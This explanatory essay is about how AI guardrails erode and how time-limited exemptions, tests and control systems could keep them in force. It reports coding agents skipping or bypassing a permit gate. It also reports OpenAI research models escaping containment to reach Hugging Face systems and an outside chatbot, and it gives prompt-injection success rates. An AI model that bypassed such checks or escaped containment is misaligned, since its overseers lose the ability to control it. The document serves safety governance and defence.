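In December 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger argued that AI companies were following the pattern Vaughan had described at NASA, where repeated success made a known danger seem acceptable. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) summarises his argument. Language models do not reliably follow instructions, especially when an attacker has planted instructions of their own, but companies still let the models take actions with serious consequences. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, so the companies become less cautious or drop human oversight. Rehberger says they confuse "the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

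A period without incidents is weak evidence that a rare danger is absent, as the tower block that went 200 days without a fire showed. Willison also worries that nobody will take prompt injection seriously until an attack causes expensive, well-publicised damage.

The permission figures fit part of the argument. Anthropic told users in writing to skip the checks only in isolated environments, and a quarter of sessions start with the checks off. But nobody has published how many of those sessions break that rule, or whether the users who break it think past success makes it safe. Willison had bypassed the prompts in the two days before he gave a talk about how dangerous that was. The benefits of uninterrupted work explain his choice better than a belief that the risk had gone away.

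Some evidence suggests that models have become reliable enough to deserve more trust, which would weaken Rehberger's case. Anthropic commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to try 72 prompt-injection attacks ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode, and even with the checks bypassed, the average success rate was 0.09 per cent. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the rate was 5.83 per cent with automatic review and 19.03 per cent with full access.

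These results are better evidence than a period without incidents, because someone was actively trying to cause harm. They are still limited, because Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks against an older Claude model, and attackers can tune theirs against the current one. Repeating one attack ten times also adds less information than trying ten different attacks, and with 72 different attacks the rule of three allows a true success rate of up to about 4 per cent. In a July 2026 working draft, the security engineer Eric Rescorla (ekr, 2026) maintains that nobody yet knows how to secure AI agents completely.

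Rehberger's argument would also be weaker if companies loosened guardrails only after testing their replacements. Anthropic did test auto mode before making it the default, which is not how NASA came to accept damaged O-rings. Google's explanation for its default-off filters is harder to judge because it includes no test results. The most convincing evidence against Rehberger's argument would be a company that tightened a guardrail again when its own measurements got worse, before anyone had been seriously harmed.

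## What would keep AI guardrails from decaying in the same way?

AI companies can borrow most of what they need from airlines, refineries and software teams. Customer exemptions are a good place to start, because several companies already grant them and Microsoft's published conditions include no end date for approvals.

### A two-week exemption from start to finish

Suppose that a poisons information centre uses an AI model to look up treatments while a doctor waits on the phone. Some pesticides affect the body in much the same way as nerve agents, so a classifier meant to block help with chemical weapons wrongly refuses 40 of the centre's 2,000 questions a day. The AI company expects to correct the classifier within two weeks. Until then it exempts the centre, and records the exemption like this:

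```yaml
exemption: 147
customer: poisons-centre
control: chemical-weapons classifier
scope: staff look-up tool only; label instead of block
reason: wrongly refuses about 40 questions a day
repair_owner: a named engineer on the classifier team
approved_by: a safety reviewer outside sales
substitute: a person reads each labelled conversation within 4 hours
starts: 2026-12-07 09:00
original_end: 2026-12-21 09:00
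current_end: 2026-12-21 09:00
renewals: 0
```

The centre's request should include some of the refused questions, so the reviewer can see they are harmless. The company should also list everything else that uses the classifier's output. If its system for spotting suspicious accounts relies on the same output, turning the classifier off could disable both, as one switch at Wang Fuk Court stopped both the pumps and the alarms.

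The account manager who wants to keep the centre as a customer should not approve the request. The engineers who built the classifier should not approve it either, since an exemption makes their classifier's false refusals less visible. At NASA, the manager who imposed the launch constraint could also waive it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, separates some of these roles for larger decisions. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the outcome. The leadership also has to think about revenue, so the board committee is probably the more independent check. The committee could not read hundreds of individual exemptions, but it could see the totals and any case in which the leadership overruled the safety staff.

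The compensating measure works like a fire watch. The classifier keeps running and labels the conversations it would have blocked, and a reviewer reads them. At three minutes each, reading 40 conversations a day takes two hours, so the company can work out in advance whether it has the staff. The reviewer needs the authority to suspend the exemption immediately, because they cannot take back an answer the centre has already received. The company can check whether anyone is reading the conversations by inserting a test conversation that clearly should not be there.

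On 21 December the exemption ends unless someone has extended it, just as a shelved alarm returns when its timer runs out. The way the company programs this is important. If a nightly job deletes expired exemptions, a fault in that job leaves every one of them in force. It is safer to check the date on each request:

```python
block = harmful and not (exemption and now < exemption.current_end)
```

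If the record is missing or out of date, the classifier blocks as usual. The company should warn the centre a few days ahead, because the sudden return of refusals could interrupt an emergency call. It also has to close off other ways around the classifier, such as a second account without it, or the time limit will achieve as little as the timers at Rotterdam did.

If the repair is late, the centre can ask for an extension, but only after an inspection. Someone from the safety team runs the refused questions through the current classifier, reads a sample of the labelled conversations and confirms that the engineer is working on the repair. Any of these checks can lead to a refusal. China Status filed its extensions without visiting the estate, so a refusal was never likely. An extension changes `current_end` but not `original_end`, so a renewed exemption doesn't look new, whereas a reviewed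 GitLab flag does. For many repairs, airlines can extend the deadline themselves only once, and the same limit would suit this case. After that, an outside reviewer should decide whether to repair, redesign or retire the control. Perhaps all poisons centres could be given a separately tested version of the classifier.

The last step is to test that the classifier is blocking harmful requests from the centre again. A general test would have passed throughout the two weeks, because the classifier still worked for everyone else. The company therefore has to send test requests through the centre's look-up tool. If the classifier blocked 48 of 50 known harmful requests before the exemption, it should block about as many now. It should also allow the harmless questions it used to refuse, or the centre will soon need another exemption.

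### Guardrails that weaken while switched on

Unlike a sprinkler valve, which is either open or shut, a classifier can be on, with every setting as approved, and still catch less than it did last month because the company has changed the model it monitors. The new model may word dangerous answers differently from the examples engineers used to train the classifier. It may also spread a task over hundreds of small steps, each of which looks harmless alone.

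OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a related problem that arose without anyone switching off a safeguard. When some staff tried a model built for long tasks, its greater persistence led to failures that the company's existing tests did not cover. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and began monitoring whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access.

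Comparing live settings with approved ones would not have caught this problem or the missing thyroid alert in Boston, where the alert's rule had not changed. A better safeguard is to record which model version each guardrail last passed its test with, and to treat that result as expired when a new version arrives. Companies can use records of past work for some of these tests. OpenAI replays its staff's recorded coding sessions to see how a new model tends to behave, according to a Japanese article on the company's safety measures, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

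### One setting and millions of conversations

The poisons centre's exemption covers 28,000 conversations in two weeks. A service that handles 100 million conversations a day reaches that number in about 24 seconds. A two-week limit that is reasonable for one small customer would therefore be far too long for a change to the default setting. Companies should set limits in conversations as well as days.

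A count of conversations doesn't reflect that some are riskier than others. A person who wants help with a weapon could gain more by stealing the password to an exempt account than by waiting for a service-wide fault. Even small exemptions from the most important classifiers therefore need close attention, especially if many people at the customer's organization can use the account.

Central control also makes disabled guardrails easier to find and restore. Researchers had to visit American homes one by one to find out whether the smoke alarms worked. An AI company can count every exempt conversation if it keeps records, and it can restore a classifier for all its customers at once.

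### Agents that can edit their own limits

A coding agent may be able to edit the files that set its permissions, whereas a faulty pressure sensor cannot rewrite the rule for when to shut down the plant. The agent may also write the program that checks its work.

In *Opt-In Isn't a Guardrail*, Meiklejohn (2026) describes building an app with AI agents that had to file a permit with every code change. The permit stated the change's size and risk and pointed to evidence that it worked. Agents skipped, broke or bypassed the permit nine times. One of the checks ran only on computers where somebody had chosen to install it. Claude wrote most of the repairs to the permit system, and Meiklejohn approved them. The agents had therefore built much of the system meant to restrain them, and one person reviewed both that system and the app.

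This is one programmer's experience with one app, but the remedy is the same however common the problem is. A guardrail's settings should be stored where the agent cannot change them, and any change should need approval from a person using an account the agent cannot access. The check should run at a point that all the agent's work must pass through.

OpenAI's halt system for research has some of these features. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks running model jobs and can stop them. It acts where the models produce their output, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) reports that if Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the system refuses all requests for model output until Control Room is back. An agent that disabled Control Room would therefore cut off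 its own output, which is the opposite of what usually happens when someone bypasses a control.

Agents can write a convincing exemption request in seconds. The reviewer should rely on evidence the agent did not produce, such as the customer's questions that the guardrail refused, and should be wary of approving a request just because the form is complete.

### When failing safe means refusing everyone

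A control fails closed if a fault in it stops the activity, and fails open if the activity continues unprotected. Control Room fails closed, but it covers research, where a mistaken halt mostly delays OpenAI's own staff. OpenAI runs its public services on a different system with its own ways of taking a model offline, and stopping those services would inconvenience far more people.

Suppose a classifier on the service with 100 million conversations a day breaks down for an hour, and one conversation in a million is a dangerous one it would have stopped. If the service failed closed, it would refuse about 4.2 million conversations to stop four. That could be worthwhile if the four people wanted help making a pathogen, but not if they wanted help writing insults.

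A company can make this choice in advance for each kind of harm. It can also choose an option between the extremes, such as refusing only questions close to the dangerous subject or switching to a less capable model until the classifier is working. Customers need a plan too. A refusal during a call to the poisons centre could endanger a patient, so its staff should have another reference to hand.

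### What OpenAI required before training resumed

OpenAI's response to a security breach in 2026 is a useful example of how an AI company restores its protections, although it concerns training and not customer exemptions. In July, one of its research models got past controls that should have kept it offline and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and software. OpenAI paused many research jobs and then reviewed whether each could safely resume, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). As of 18 August, a significant number were still waiting to move to more secure systems. This is close to the rule for nuclear reactors, under which work stops until the protection is restored.

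The new protections soon failed in part. On 20 September a model in training reached an outside chatbot from an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed. The job ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch failed*.

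OpenAI suspended the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It said work would resume only after it had validated its fixes and completed more adversarial testing, in which testers try to defeat the controls. The model involved would not resume training at all. OpenAI also added blocks in two independent layers, so that a single mistake should no longer give a model a connection.

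OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, says the company now trains its frontier models without an internet connection and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. It also says that groups of the company's strongest models keep trying to break out of the training environment. These attempts have found weaknesses, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*. That is a good reason to continue them even after an attempt finds none.

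Control Room can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of receiving the instruction, and OpenAI is working to reduce that delay to zero. The instruction itself could take much longer to arrive. Under the targets OpenAI published in August, an alert could take 30 minutes, and staff then had another 30 minutes to show that it was false before they were expected to pause the job. OpenAI now stops a job automatically if its monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, which removes much of that wait in the most urgent cases. An automatic stop failed in September, so regular drills of the whole sequence, from detection to halt, would probably improve safety more than eliminating the 35-second delay.

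OpenAI also says it investigates any safeguard failure, whether or not it caused harm, and discloses the failure publicly where possible and appropriate. Any employee can propose a case for disclosure, and the company's safety advisory group settles disagreements. This process could expose a broken classifier, but it might not expose an exemption that someone approved and then forgot, because the company could regard the classifier as working as instructed.

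### Would existing rules catch an overdue exemption?

AI companies' published safety policies mostly concern which protections a model needs. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found measures to reduce the risks of deployment in 12 companies' policies. A company can have such a measure and still exempt some customers from it for years, so how a policy treats exceptions is more revealing than whether it includes the measure.

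OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* comes closest to proposing an answer for training. It argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward. A full safety case, a complete argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, remains an aspiration. These safety documents would be a natural place to list every safeguard that is off and the date it is due back on.

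European and Californian rules rely more on regular reviews and reports. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets them. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI reassesses its reports on covered models at least every six months under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and revises them if later training or new connections to other software raise the risk. Revising reports after later training addresses the problem of a guardrail weakened by a model update. But six months is too long for the poisons centre's exemption, which could be more than five months overdue at the next review if it began just after the last one.

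California's law, SB 53, relies on companies to design their own ways of managing risk and disclose the evidence behind them, and it gives public bodies power to verify what companies say. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, says that California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Incident reports are valuable, but like accident investigations, they may never mention an overdue exemption that has not yet contributed to any harm, so someone also needs to keep a list of exemptions and check it.

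Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House accord, a set of voluntary commitments, in September 2026. The accord now has dates.

| By the end of | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over model safety, appoint an outside auditor, and publish a plan with dates for technical safety controls |
| January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls, and try to convene an independent committee of its board to check that it is keeping to the accord |

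*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract. The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, describes controls that should keep models from accessing "digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Such access is closer to the containment failures at OpenAI than to customer exemptions.

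Still, the companies have until the end of January to settle their minimum standards, and a rule on disabled safeguards could fit in a paragraph. It could require them to name an owner and record the original end date for every disabled safeguard, test each one when it is turned back on, and let the auditor see the full list. The UK's AI Security Institute could do something similar through its work with developers on best practice. It does not seek to impose requirements, but it believes AI progress has outpaced several of the practices companies use to manage risk (*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, 2026).

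### Numbers a company could publish

Publishing five totals every quarter would be enough to show whether a company's exemptions were accumulating. The company would not need to name the exempt customers, since doing so could help attackers choose a target.

| Measure | How to count it | Problem it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Exemptions in force | On the last day of the quarter, with the number of conversations covered | A growing backlog, or one very large exemption |
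| Median age | From the original start date, ignoring renewals | Exemptions that stay for months |
| Share past expiry | Use the original end date, even if someone has granted more time | Routine renewal |
| Median time to restoration | From the start until the guardrail passes its test, using survival analysis to include unfinished cases | Slow repairs |
| Failed restoration tests | As a share of all tests after exemptions end | Guardrails that came back only on paper |

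No single number is enough to monitor exemptions. Suppose a company has 200 exemptions, of which 120 began in the past two weeks and 80 are overdue by up to a year. The median age is under two weeks, which looks excellent, but 40 per cent of the exemptions are past their expiry dates.

A company could also reduce all five numbers to zero by making the weaker setting the default, because nobody would then need an exemption. It should publish changes to the defaults too, with test results from before and after. Google's documentation on its default-off filters lacks such results. An auditor can check the totals by choosing exemptions at random and testing the guardrail on those accounts. If the guardrail works on all 100 tested accounts whose exemptions have supposedly ended, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident, by the rule of three, that the true failure rate is no more than about 3 per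 cent.

AI companies could supply the kind of evidence that is missing for airlines and nuclear plants. For low-risk filters, a company could set a random half of its new exemptions to expire automatically and send reminders to the owners of the rest. After three months, it could compare how many exemptions in each group were still in force and how many customers had complained or left.

### The case against heavy process

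Each of these steps takes time, and false refusals continue in the meantime. If the poisons centre waits a week for approval, the classifier will wrongly refuse another 280 questions. The centre's staff may switch to a model with no such classifier, which would protect them less than a well-run exemption would. Stronger safeguards also cost money. OpenAI estimated in August that its monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the model use it monitored, and said that securing its research systems had caused great expense and delay.

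Meiklejohn's permit system shows how a gate can do harm even when it works as designed. One evening in April 2026, while users were discussing a live concert, a faulty change made every page of the app go blank. The change had a permit, evidence and passing tests, but the tests ran while the page was loading and missed the crash that followed. Reversing the change in the normal way meant waiting about ten minutes for the permit check and other tests, so Meiklejohn bypassed them and restored an earlier version directly.

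An earlier version of the gate locked everyone out. Each time someone tried to submit a change, the system wrote a new evidence file, then rejected the submission because a file had changed. An exemption system could fail in a similar way. For example, it might require a test to pass before anyone could turn a guardrail back on, even though the test needed the guardrail to be on.

These problems are reasons to make the process lighter where the risk is low. A novelist's request for a looser filter on violent scenes may need only an end date and an automatic check, while a request for an exemption from a chemical-weapons classifier should go to a human reviewer. In urgent cases, a reviewer on duty could immediately grant a 24-hour exemption and leave the full decision to the next day. Returning to a version that recently worked should also need fewer checks than a new change, as long as someone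 confirms afterwards that the older version has not brought back weaker guardrails.

A small company that can manage only part of the process should keep the automatic end date and the test through the customer's own account. Forms and signatures are easier to drop because they depend on someone checking that they are accurate. Meiklejohn's most useful repair was also a test, which opens the app's pages and blocks the release if one crashes.
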